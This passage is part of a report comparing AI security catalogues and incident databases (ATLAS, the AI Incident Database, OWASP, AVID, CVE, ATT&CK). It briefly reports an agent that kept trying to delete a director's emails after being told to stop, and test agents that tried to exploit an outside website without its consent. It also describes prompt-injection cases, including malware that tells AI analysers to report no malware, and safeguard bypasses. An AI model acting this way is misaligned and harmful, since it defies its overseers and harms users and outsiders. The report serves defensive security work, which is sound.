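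Government guidance also treats threats to data as continuing after release. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists the same three data risks for operating and monitoring a system as for the stage before: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift (gradual change in the data).

The phase model still works well for attacks that change a model's weights, because training has a clear start and end. For retrieved documents and memories, it is more useful to record when the system stored, read and acted on each piece of content. MITRE comes close to this in its mitigation for agent memory (AML.M0031), which covers a memory's creation, use, deletion and recovery. MITRE advises operators to record the source of each update and keep earlier versions that they know to be good. An operator who discovers a false memory can then trace it to the email that caused it and restore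 the earlier version, which is much easier than removing a backdoor from a trained model.

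## Vulnerabilities, incidents and ranked risks: the other kinds of record

ATLAS, ENISA and NIST mainly describe kinds of attack. A company that runs an AI product also has narrower questions, such as whether its version has a known flaw and whether similar products have harmed anyone. Other catalogues answer these with different kinds of record. Prompt injection, for example, appears in all of them:

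| Kind of record | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | How do attackers work? | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) in ATLAS |
| Vulnerability | What is weak in this product? | CVE-2025-32018, a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let a malicious document make its agent write files |
| Incident | What happened? | Incident 1556 in the AI Incident Database, in which someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens |
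| Ranked risk | What should we worry about first? | Prompt injection, in first place on OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications |

An entry in one kind of record does not imply an entry in another. A researcher can find a vulnerability that nobody ever exploits, and an incident can happen without anyone identifying the weakness behind it. A risk can also fall in the rankings without becoming less serious, because other risks have become more serious.

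### What the AI Incident Database counts

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit, maintains the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a meaningful part. Editors check that a specific event occurred and that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't qualify if nobody relied on it.

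An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because its own safeguard worked.

Hazards that have not yet led to an event are called "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explain that a backlog of issues built up in the database's first two years because the definition of an incident required an event. They compare issues to vulnerabilities in computer security.

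The word "alleged" is important because editors record what public sources report and do not decide whether it is true. This is also why so many of the titles contain "reportedly".

The AI Incident Database keeps reports and incidents separate. A report is one source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident is the editors' summary of the event. A lawsuit about an event already in the database becomes another report on the same incident. Krawczyk and colleagues cite figures for March 2026 of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident. By mid-November, the highest incident number on the database's home page was 1828.

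These totals depend partly on editors' choices. For example, Atherton and McGregor let a scam campaign and a single event within it have separate records if both are useful. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some kinds are inherently hard to index.

### Most of these incidents are not attacks on AI

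The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts them into ten groups. The largest are scams and impersonation (27 incidents), political influence operations (25), errors in legal filings and other formal documents (19), and accidents and other problems with robots, vehicles and similar systems (18). In a typical scam, the criminal targets a person using AI that is working as intended.

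Only 11 of the 148 are in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and some of those are not attacks on AI either. One is about an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite being told to stop. In another, an attacker reportedly used AI to help break into a cloud account. At least three involve an attack on an AI system: the Morse code prompt, hidden instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court, and the takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support bot.

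These numbers don't reliably measure how often each kind of harm happens. Atherton warns that clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, the batch includes many incidents from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and then searched earlier local coverage.

Tests can also produce incidents. In Incident 1828, AI agents being evaluated by the safety-testing company Trajectory Labs in October 2026 tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The incident involved three events, and Epoch AI had neither approved the first nor been warned of it. A test that stays in a laboratory would not normally count as an incident, but this one affected outsiders.

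The database has optional fields for the attacker's intent, the type of harm, the sector, the cause of failure and the lifecycle phase. These come from separate taxonomies, including one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and one called Goals, Methods and Failures. Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors fill these fields inconsistently and that most records have only basic fields, such as the title, date, description and organisations involved. Filtering by intent would therefore miss an unknown number of attacks, so it is safer to search the descriptions and read the results.

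Krawczyk and colleagues still consider the AI Incident Database and ATLAS the most mature and reliable of the sources they reviewed. The database's core records are good evidence that someone reported a harm, but they often have less technical detail than a defender would want.

### OWASP's ranked lists

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a list of risks for developers who build products on large language models. The third and newest edition came out in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a security company, compares it with the 2025 edition:

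| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | An input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The application reveals confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A component from someone else is unsafe |
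| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the model or the data it learns from |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use overloads the service, runs up costs or lets an attacker copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A false answer is credible enough to influence a decision |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | Users can extract instructions, tool descriptions or other text they should not see |
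| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The database that finds documents for the model is insecure |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The application passes the model's output to other software without proper checks |

Two of the ten risks, misinformation and excessive agency, can cause harm without an attacker. In that respect the list is broader than ATLAS, although it covers only applications of language models.

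Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes about which risks mattered most. OWASP (2026) reports that hundreds of experts contributed to the new edition, which also draws on records of past incidents. The project's co-chair, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that it collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The ranking weights the vote at 75% and the incident data at 25%.

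Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have missed the top ten based on the data alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP explains the difference by saying that companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This may be true, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were simply uncommon.

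The data sources suggest another explanation. Vulnerability databases rarely assign numbers to weaknesses in models, and they may classify a prompt injection by its result, such as an unauthorised file write. They also list flaws that nobody has exploited, so some of OWASP's "incidents" may not be events.

Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking low in the vote and high in the data. Invicti thinks practitioners underestimate it because they picture a person reading a chatbot's answer, whereas an agent may act on a false answer immediately. But a database of harms is also likely to contain many false answers, because lawyers and journalists who publish them tend to get caught. It seems reasonable to give data with these problems a quarter of the weight.

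OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, which it described as grounded in real attacks and mitigations. Invicti explains that the original list covers models used as components in an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. A company that uses agents needs both lists. For example, the Postmark attack involved an agent's tools, but it was also a supply chain attack, a category ranked fourth on the original list.

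OWASP's AI Exchange is an unranked reference work. It grew out of the organisation's AI Security and Privacy Guide, which Krawczyk and colleagues describe as a list of common attacks, such as poisoning, with recommended controls. Contributors update the Exchange continuously rather than in annual editions. It covers AI in general, so it is a better choice than either Top 10 for a company mainly worried about, for example, an image classifier.

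The ranked lists help a team that has time to address only a few problems. But they rank risks for a typical application, and the order may be very different for a particular company. For example, excessive agency hardly matters for a chatbot with no tools.

### AVID and the problem of defining a vulnerability

AVID records failures of AI systems, including many that have nothing to do with security. Its own taxonomy, described in AVID's *Taxonomy Library*, has three domains:

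- Security includes poisoning, model theft and compromised suppliers.
- Ethics includes bias, toxic output and misinformation.
- Performance includes changes in the data, poor accuracy, and weaknesses in privacy and safety.

For example, one report in the Ethics domain is about a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Its rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" depended on the country named. Nobody attacked the model, so the case would not belong in ATLAS.

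AVID also has codes for six lifecycle stages, from L01 for understanding the business to L06 for deployment. They are similar to the six phases in ATLAS, but AVID has separate stages for understanding the business and understanding the data, and no stage for monitoring and maintenance.

AVID was very small until recently. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports, and thought the project needed more contributors. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes a 2026 rebuild that added 277 reports and narrowed the scope to general-purpose AI, such as language models and the agents and software built on them. Users can now apply several taxonomies to the records, including AVID's own. Software can also import ATLAS case studies and CVE records, or draft a report from a web page.

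The new total overstates how many separate problems AVID records, because at least 51 of the reports cover the same model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. Each of these reports gives the result of one test, or one group of related tests, run by an automated scanner called garak.

In AVID, a report describes one occurrence of a failure, and a vulnerability is a failure that recurs. The rebuild added no vulnerabilities. Majumdar explains that the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, so AVID is publishing only reports for now.

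The reports illustrate the disagreement. In the list on AVID's *Database* page, the first 58 reports for 2026 all have CVE numbers. Most describe ordinary flaws in software used with AI, such as missing permission checks. The next 66 are about jailbreaks and prompt injections, and none has a CVE number in its title.

### Why CVE numbers fit AI badly

The CVE format suits flaws like one found in OpenClaw, an AI agent program. According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, CVE-2026-53825 let certain users import files they should not have been able to read. It affected versions before 2026.4.7, so users can check their version and update. Although OpenClaw is an AI agent, the flaw is a familiar one in how programs handle file locations.

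Most of AVID's jailbreak reports describe prompts that worked on several models, so no single company is responsible for the problem, and there may be no patched version to install. Models' answers also vary, so a prompt that succeeds once may fail the next time. AVID deals with this by grading the evidence on a scale that CVE records lack. An "issue" rests on one or a few examples, an "advisory" on several incidents, and a "measurement" on numerical results. A "detection" is a measurement that passes a threshold or statistical test for being critical.

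Prompt injection can still get a CVE number when it causes a specific failure in a specific product. The Cursor flaw got one, and so did EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. This largely fits NVIDIA's view that CVE numbers belong to applications and frameworks rather than to models.

Even for applications, researchers and vendors can disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. MITRE records that in the AIKatz exercise (AML.CS0036), researchers at Lumia Security stole login tokens from the memory of desktop applications for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. These tokens show a service that the user has already signed in, so the researchers could use them to impersonate the user, read old conversations and insert prompts that would affect later ones.

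None of the three vendors treated this as a qualifying flaw:

- Anthropic closed the report as informational because attacks that start on the user's own computer were out of scope.
- Microsoft decided that the attack did not bypass a security boundary, which it would have to do to get a CVE number.
- OpenAI also closed the report as informational, and said it was up to Microsoft to patch the behaviour.

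The vendors have a reasonable case. The attacker must already have access to the victim's computer, and someone with that access can often steal tokens from a web browser or record what the user types. Changing one application might give little protection. The same argument would apply to many programs without AI.

However, the consequences may be worse for an AI assistant. Its conversations can contain a lot of private information, and instructions an attacker inserts may keep affecting its answers after the victim has removed the malware. A company might therefore want to watch for this attack even if it agrees that the applications have no flaw. ATLAS suits such cases because MITRE can record how an attack works without deciding who is at fault.

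### Attempts to extend the rules

The CVE Program's AI working group has been drafting guidance on when to assign numbers. AVID is instead collecting reports first and working with other organisations towards a standard definition. This avoids losing evidence in the meantime, but users have to work out from the reports which problems recur.

Severity scores raise similar difficulties. The usual scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10 and reflects factors such as how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and what damage it allows. OWASP is developing a version for AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*. An early draft adds factors such as the ethical implications, the consequences of a wrong decision and the quality of the organisation's governance. These are relevant to risk, but they depend heavily on who is using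 the system. The same weakness could be trivial in a film recommender and dangerous in a hospital, so a single published score would be hard to interpret.

Krawczyk and colleagues describe another proposal, which records where in the lifecycle a weakness lies and which qualities it damages, such as accuracy or privacy. It then rates the impact on seven levels, from normal functioning to full control by the attacker. This is closer to what a defender needs, but the rating still depends on what the system is connected to.

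Disclosure rules may matter more than CVE numbers or scores. The outcomes of the AIKatz reports depended partly on what each vendor had decided to accept. A vendor could keep its strict test for a CVE number and use a separate channel to accept reports of jailbreaks, biased answers and attacks on a user's own computer. Researchers would then have somewhere to report real problems that have no patch.

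### Indicators of compromise for models and datasets

Defenders can't use any of these records to tell whether a particular file is dangerous, so security teams also share indicators of compromise, which are evidence that a system or file may be malicious or under an attacker's control. Common examples are the internet addresses that malware contacts and the hashes of known malicious files. The checksums that can protect web-scale datasets are the same kind of hash.

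Krawczyk and colleagues list indicators for the two malicious models that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face. The indicators include the repository names, an internet address and four file hashes, two for each model (one for its PyTorch file and one for its pickle file). A company can quickly compare these hashes with those of its own files, without loading a model and risking an infection.

An exact hash stops matching as soon as the file changes. The list uses SHA-1 hashes, which are 160 bits long. Changing one bit of the file flips about half of the hash's bits on average, so the new hash has no useful resemblance to the old one. An attacker could alter one weight by an amount too small to affect the model's answers, and the file would no longer match. A user who innocently fine-tunes a poisoned model, compresses it or saves it in another format also changes the hash, but the model may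 keep the backdoor.

This makes exact hashes much better for confirming that a file is good than for recognising one that is bad. A developer checking a file against a trusted publisher's checksum wants any change to cause a mismatch, while someone checking against a list of malicious files wants slightly altered copies to match too.

Similarity hashing is meant to solve the second problem by giving similar files similar codes. A scanner can compare two codes by their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 have a distance of 1. The scanner could flag any model whose code is within a chosen distance of a known malicious model's code. Allowing a larger distance catches more altered copies but causes more false alarms.

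Krawczyk and colleagues review several methods:

- Fuzzy hashing looks for partial matches between files. Analysts already use it to find modified malware.
- TLSH and LZJD, also from malware analysis, produce short summaries that a program can compare quickly.
- Deep hashing first extracts features, such as a model's weights and architecture or a numerical summary of a dataset, and turns them into a short code.

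These methods are promising, but they are harder to apply to models. Many harmless models are fine-tuned copies of the same few originals, so they are very similar. A poisoned copy of a popular model may be much more similar to the clean original than to any other poisoned model. Similarity can show that two models are related, but not which of them has a backdoor. Fine-tuning may also change most of a model's weights slightly, which could defeat methods that look for unchanged pieces of a file.

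Datasets have the same problem on a smaller scale. A single hash for a whole dataset changes if a developer removes one picture. Separate hashes for each picture avoid this, but an attacker can change a poisoned picture's hash by resizing it.

For prompt injection, the nearest equivalent to a list of malicious files is a dataset of example attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an assessment by the security company HiddenLayer, which recommended only four of the 11 datasets it reviewed. HiddenLayer did not recommend the largest, which had 602,000 samples, because it had no labels and covered a narrow range of attacks. Even a good dataset is more useful for testing a detector than for matching prompts directly, because an attacker can always reword an instruction.

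Krawczyk and colleagues leave designing and testing AI-specific indicators to future research. Possible signs of tampering include unusual outputs and suspicious updates to a model. Until such indicators are available, a company can use exact hashes to catch unmodified copies of known malicious files, but a file that matches no known hash may still be dangerous.

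## What counts as an attack on AI, and what counts as evidence of one

A file whose hash matches known malware is almost certainly malicious, but the evidence for an attack method is harder to judge. The method may have worked only in a university laboratory, or it may have worked against a commercial product or for a criminal with a real victim. MITRE labels the techniques and case studies in ATLAS to show which of these applies.

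### The labels

Maturity is the label for the evidence behind a technique. MITRE introduced it in September 2025, with three levels:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that it has been effective in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident targeting an AI system.

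Visitors to the ATLAS website can now filter the matrix by maturity, which Cunningham and Dotter describe as a way to prioritise between emerging and mature threats.

Each case study is labeled either "incident", for activity by a real threat actor, or "exercise", for an attack by researchers or a red team.

The maturity labels depend on what evidence MITRE has collected, so they can look odd. For example, MITRE labels searching preprint repositories for a target's research as Demonstrated but searching journals for it as only Feasible, although an attacker who reads preprints presumably reads journals too. This is probably because ATLAS has a case study in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a preprint to build a stand-in for a detector of malware traffic. The labels also don't measure frequency, so a technique that one criminal has used once can have the same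 label as phishing.

### Who carries out the attacks and who reports them

MITRE's July 2026 ATLAS data file contains 68 case studies, of which 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises. The proportion of incidents has hardly changed as ATLAS has grown. Incidents make up six of the 22 case studies MITRE created by the end of 2023, and 12 of the 46 it has added since the start of 2025.

Security companies carried out 27 of the exercises. Individual researchers carried out ten, half of them from one blog, Embrace the Red. Academic teams, some with industry partners, carried out six, and Microsoft's teams five. The other two came from MITRE and the news site Cybernews.

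Security companies also reported eight of the 18 incidents. Six other reports came from the company or project whose product the attacker had targeted or abused. Only one came from a government body, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, which reported LAMEHUG.

MITRE CTID (2024), the MITRE centre that works with companies on defence research, describes its new case studies as based on real attacks or realistic red-team exercises. The companies that supply these case studies have commercial reasons for doing so. Trend Micro announced its contribution, AML.CS0028, in a post that also promoted its security platform. The company had found over 8,000 exposed registries, which are stores of packaged software, containing more than 1,000 AI models. About 70% of the registries let outsiders change their contents. Zenity helped write the first ATLAS techniques for attacks on agents and also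 supplied two of the case studies, both based on red-team exercises it carried out on Microsoft's Copilot products.

The findings can still be correct. Security companies see a lot of malware, and several firms confirmed the flaws in their products by fixing them. But researchers choose what to study, and a flaw in a famous product gets more attention. In 24 of the 50 exercises, the listed target includes a product from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. A model that a hospital or factory built for its own use is much less likely to appear.

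### What the exercises can tell a defender

The difference between the two types of case study is largest for prompt injection. It is mentioned in the titles or summaries of 20 exercises but only one incident, and in that incident the injection did not work when researchers tested it. Someone who read only one type would think prompt injection was either the main way criminals attack AI, based on the exercises, or something that almost never happens, based on the incidents.

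The ATLAS counts are good evidence of what researchers look for, but not of how often each attack happens. Attackers may be using prompt injection without anyone noticing, or victims may not be reporting it. ATLAS also lacks at least one case recorded in the AI Incident Database, in which a Morse code prompt reportedly moved $200,000 in tokens. OWASP found a similar mismatch between what practitioners fear and what public databases contain.

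The main argument for recording exercises anyway is that they can give a warning before anyone gets hurt. In EchoLeak, for example, researchers at Aim Security found that even an unopened email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data. According to MITRE, Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. In another exercise, Microsoft researchers found that Anthropic's Claude Code could leak secret keys when it processed text from strangers on GitHub. They told Anthropic on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed the problem on 5 May.

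Ray is a free program for running AI workloads across many machines. Attackers had been taking over exposed Ray systems for at least seven months before researchers at the security company Oligo discovered the campaign. Oligo estimated that the compromised machines were worth nearly $1 billion.

An attack can also hit the target a warning identified but use a different method. In April 2025, Invariant Labs showed that an agent's tool could steal a user's credentials through instructions hidden in the tool's description. The Postmark attack five months later used no hidden instructions, so a check for them would have missed it.

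A security team can reasonably use the exercises to decide what to test and the incidents to decide what is urgent, but it should not use either to estimate how likely it is to be attacked.

### Cases near the line

Some of the incidents MITRE lists involved no criminal. In 2020, a misconfigured server let anyone register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. MITRE lists this as an incident, although it names researchers at the security company spiderSilk as the actor. They found credentials that opened Clearview's cloud storage, which held 70,000 video samples. The later steps in MITRE's entry describe what attackers could have done next, such as corrupting future versions of the product.

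One of those hypothetical steps uses the technique Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which is rated Realized. Other incidents may also support that rating, and criminals have very likely downloaded public models. Still, a reader who wants to know why a technique is rated Realized should check the steps.

Other incidents have no identified victim. One example is ProKYC, a tool that makes fake identity documents and deepfake videos to get past the checks that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges run on new customers. Researchers at Cato Networks found criminals selling it, which is good evidence of demand. But the ATLAS procedure describes how a buyer could use the tool, not what any particular buyer did.

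Exercises can also affect people who never agreed to take part. In one involving the agent program OpenClaw, 16 users ran a researcher's poisoned add-on within eight hours. Catalogues can classify such cases differently. For example, language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker could publish malware under one of the invented names. ATLAS lists work on this problem by two security companies as an exercise, but the AI Incident Database records it as Incident 731. The ATLAS label depends mainly on who acted and why, while inclusion in the AI Incident Database depends on whether harm occurred or nearly did.

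### Incidents that did little

In June 2025, Check Point Research described malware called Skynet, which someone in the Netherlands had uploaded to VirusTotal. It contained a message telling any language model that examined it to report that no malware was found. The message did not work on the models Check Point tried. The rest of the program was unfinished. It collected files from the computer but only printed them on the screen, without sending them anywhere.

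MITRE lists Skynet as an incident (AML.CS0043). Malware authors were evidently starting to think about AI detectors, and a better-worded message might succeed. But the case exposes a problem with the maturity scale. A technique could reach the highest level, Realized, without having worked, because that level requires only that a threat actor has used it. The lower level, Demonstrated, requires that the technique has been effective.

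The Amazon Q case (AML.CS0047) came much closer to causing harm. Amazon Q is an AI assistant that is also available as an extension for a popular code editor. On 13 July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the extension's repository. The code was supposed to start an agent and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon included it in an official release on 17 July, acknowledged the problem on 23 July and had withdrawn that version by 25 July.

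According to Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the malicious code failed to run because of a syntax error, not because a defence stopped it. The case is therefore strong evidence that an attacker can get destructive instructions into a widely used AI product, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have obeyed them. AWS also says that no customer suffered damage. It was well placed to know, but it had an obvious interest in reporting no damage.

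The phishing attack in AML.CS0032 fooled one model but not the system it was part of. A commercial phishing detector used several image models, each looking for a different sign of phishing. Attackers changed the logos on their pages by hand and fooled the model that recognised imitations of famous brands, but the detector's other components still flagged the pages. MITRE calls the case "attempted evasion" in its title.

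The case is a warning to developers who use that kind of logo model on its own, but it is mildly reassuring to those who combine several models, at least about the attacks Norton's researchers found in the detector's logs.

MITRE could make such cases easier to interpret by recording separately who attempted each step and whether it worked. The Amazon Q record would then show that the attacker got into the supply chain but that the final step failed.

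### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and stolen AI

Evidence that an attack happened does not settle whether it belongs in a catalogue of attacks on AI. News reports often use "AI attack" for three different things:

| Kind of attack | What the attacker does | Example | What a defender needs to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on AI | Makes an AI system misbehave, or steals or corrupts part of it | The man who fooled ID.me's face checks by wearing wigs | The system's inputs, data, model and tools |
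| Attack that uses AI | Uses AI as a tool against something else | Hacking campaigns run with AI agents | Whatever the attacker is after, often ordinary computers |
| Theft of AI services | Runs models on someone else's account | Criminals who resell access to cloud models | Passwords, keys and cloud accounts |

The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) describes an attack that uses AI. Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, used AI agents called ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, and investigators confirmed that nine of them had been broken into and showed further activity afterwards. An organisation with no AI of its own could be a victim of this campaign.

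SesameOp (AML.CS0042) is harder to classify. This espionage malware received commands and returned encrypted results through OpenAI's API. MITRE lists the API as the target, but the attacker was spying on the organisation whose computers were infected. As far as the record shows, the attacker used OpenAI's service only to relay messages, and nobody fooled or altered a model.

Including SesameOp is still useful to defenders, who could easily mistake its traffic for normal use of AI. In February 2026, after SesameOp had been used in a real attack, Check Point demonstrated a similar method that works through the public web pages of Grok and Microsoft Copilot. This method needs no account or API key, so the AI provider cannot stop it by cancelling one.

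The theft of AI services is called "LLMjacking". In May 2024, the security company Sysdig reported that criminals were using stolen credentials to reach language models in victims' cloud accounts (AML.CS0030). They quietly checked which models each account could use, then set up a relay that let other criminals use those models. Their tools could work with ten AI services. Sysdig estimated that unauthorised use of a single Claude 2 model could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day.

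The models in these accounts worked normally. Most defences against LLMjacking are ones any cloud customer should have, such as protecting keys and setting spending alerts. The main new features are the size of the bill and what the buyers can do with the models.

A single operation can also combine all three kinds of attack. Storm-2139, a group that Microsoft sued, collected customers' credentials exposed online and used them to get into AI accounts (AML.CS0057). It built tools to bypass the safeguards of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Its users then made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Using the credentials was theft of services, bypassing the safeguards was an attack on AI, and making the images was a harmful use of AI against other people.

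### Where ATLAS ends and ATT&CK begins

ATLAS includes some cases in which AI was only the attacker's tool, such as LAMEHUG and SesameOp, so it does not divide neatly from ATT&CK into attacks on AI and everything else. MITRE gives LAMEHUG's target as Ukraine's security and defence sector. This seems not to fit the definition of Realized, which refers to incidents that target an AI system.

ATT&CK has also moved towards ATLAS. Version 20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026, has 227 techniques for business networks, five more than the April version. It includes a campaign in which attackers used AI to help them break into Mexican government systems. This campaign fits ATT&CK because the targets were ordinary systems. But *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, reports that the release also added prompt injection and the theft of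 information through AI agents. Both are attacks on AI that ATLAS already had techniques for.

The overlap makes sense for defenders. Many companies now have AI agents on their networks, and their security staff may use only ATT&CK. If it left out prompt injection, those staff would have no name for something they need to detect. But the overlap also means that nobody can now count attacks on AI by counting ATLAS entries, or separate them from other attacks by checking which catalogue an analyst used.

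If a change to a model, its data or an agent's permissions would have prevented the harm in a particular case, ATLAS is likely to have the more detailed advice. If better protection of passwords and networks would have prevented it, ATT&CK is probably enough. The Storm-2139 case would need both.

### Anthropic's map of AI-enabled attacks

The largest public study of how attackers use a model comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, extracted the attack methods and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 ATT&CK tactics at the time and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

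Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. They used it to develop tools in 574 cases (69%), 560 of which included malware. About 65% used it to disguise files or code, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds three parts: how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. A traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Because their score adds its parts, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim can still get a high score. However, the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

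Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues note that lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities in their scoring, so its link with high scores may partly result from that weighting. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

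The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk, with a correlation of only 0.27. The clearest example is the group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. It got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had connected Claude to hacking tools and let it run much of the operation, including deciding what to do next.

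ATT&CK has no identifiers for that kind of independence, and Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is discussing the problem with MITRE. ATLAS partly solves this, because its case studies link each step to the next, but the procedures have no field for recording whether a person or a model chose the step.

All 13,873 observations fitted into a version of ATT&CK released before the October 2026 additions. This is limited evidence that attacks with AI mostly use familiar methods and do not need a separate catalogue, because Guru and colleagues studied only accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. They also saw only people who used Claude and got caught, and what those people asked a model to do is not always what they went on to do. The study is much better evidence of what help attackers want from AI than of how much damage they cause with it.

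### Distillation: an attack or a business dispute?

The most contested incident in ATLAS is AML.CS0056. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. According to MITRE's summary, the companies used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to try to reproduce Claude's abilities in areas such as writing code and using tools.

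That averages about 670 queries per account. A busy customer could send that many, so a provider that looked at one account at a time might see nothing unusual. To detect such a campaign, the provider has to find connections between accounts.

Three US security agencies later accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). This adds some support to Anthropic's account, since the agencies may have their own evidence. But the US government is competing with China over AI, so it is not neutral.

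The opposing view is that distillation is ordinary engineering. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), notes that it is common and not in itself illegal, and that Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks that July. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using distillation to build competing models, but breaking a contract is not usually enough to make a customer a "threat actor". People also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

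MITRE takes a position on several of these questions by listing the case as an incident. It accepts Anthropic's version of the facts, since the record cites only Anthropic's own report and includes no response from the three companies. It treats a model's abilities as the provider's asset, even after the provider has sold the answers that reveal them. It also treats the provider's permission as what distinguishes a customer from an attacker.

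The last assumption is fairly consistent with the rest of ATLAS. MITRE says the exercise that imitated commercial translation services showed that an adversary could steal a model. NIST's taxonomy also lists model extraction as an attack, whoever does it. Deception would be a stronger reason for the label than the training itself. If a company opens thousands of accounts under false names to avoid a ban, most security staff would recognise that as hostile, whether or not distillation is legal.

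Two other claims in the record are harder to defend. MITRE writes that the companies undermined "Anthropic's export controls", although export controls are government rules. It also says that distilled models lack the safeguards that prevent dangerous uses. That may be true of these models, but it depends on what safety training their developers added, and MITRE cites no tests of them. MITRE seems to have repeated an interested party's argument along with its evidence in both cases.

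A company that sells access to a model can use the record without settling any of this, because it would look for the same pattern of accounts either way. The label matters more to someone who cites ATLAS as evidence of how often criminals or hostile states attack AI. That person should probably leave the case out of the count, or at least say that it is included.

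## How government threat reports enter the catalogues

MITRE's record of the distillation campaigns is based on one company's account of attacks on itself. Government agencies can sometimes supply more independent evidence, and some of what they know is hard to get elsewhere.

### What agencies can find out

Agencies can make organisations report attacks. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, for example, hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. Security companies, by contrast, mostly hear from their own customers, who may ask them to keep quiet. But mandatory reporting covers only serious incidents. An attack that shut down a hospital's X-ray model would probably qualify, but a failed prompt injection would not.

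Some agencies also collect data themselves. Ukraine's State Cyber Protection Centre processed 1,042 incidents in 2024, most of which involved attackers spreading malware to spy or steal money. It gets some of its data from sensors in the networks of the organisations it protects, under rules it traces to a 2020 government resolution. CERT-EU, which defends the EU's own institutions, can also see attacks on their suppliers. Its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* describes malicious activity affecting 32 service providers. A break-in at one provider, which had access to an institution's internal systems, led to a significant incident.

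Agencies are also better placed to identify the state behind an attack, because they can combine technical traces with secret intelligence. However, outsiders often can't check the conclusion, and a government may have political reasons for naming a rival. Finally, because agencies have official standing, a government can turn their findings into a code of practice or a law, which a security company can't do.

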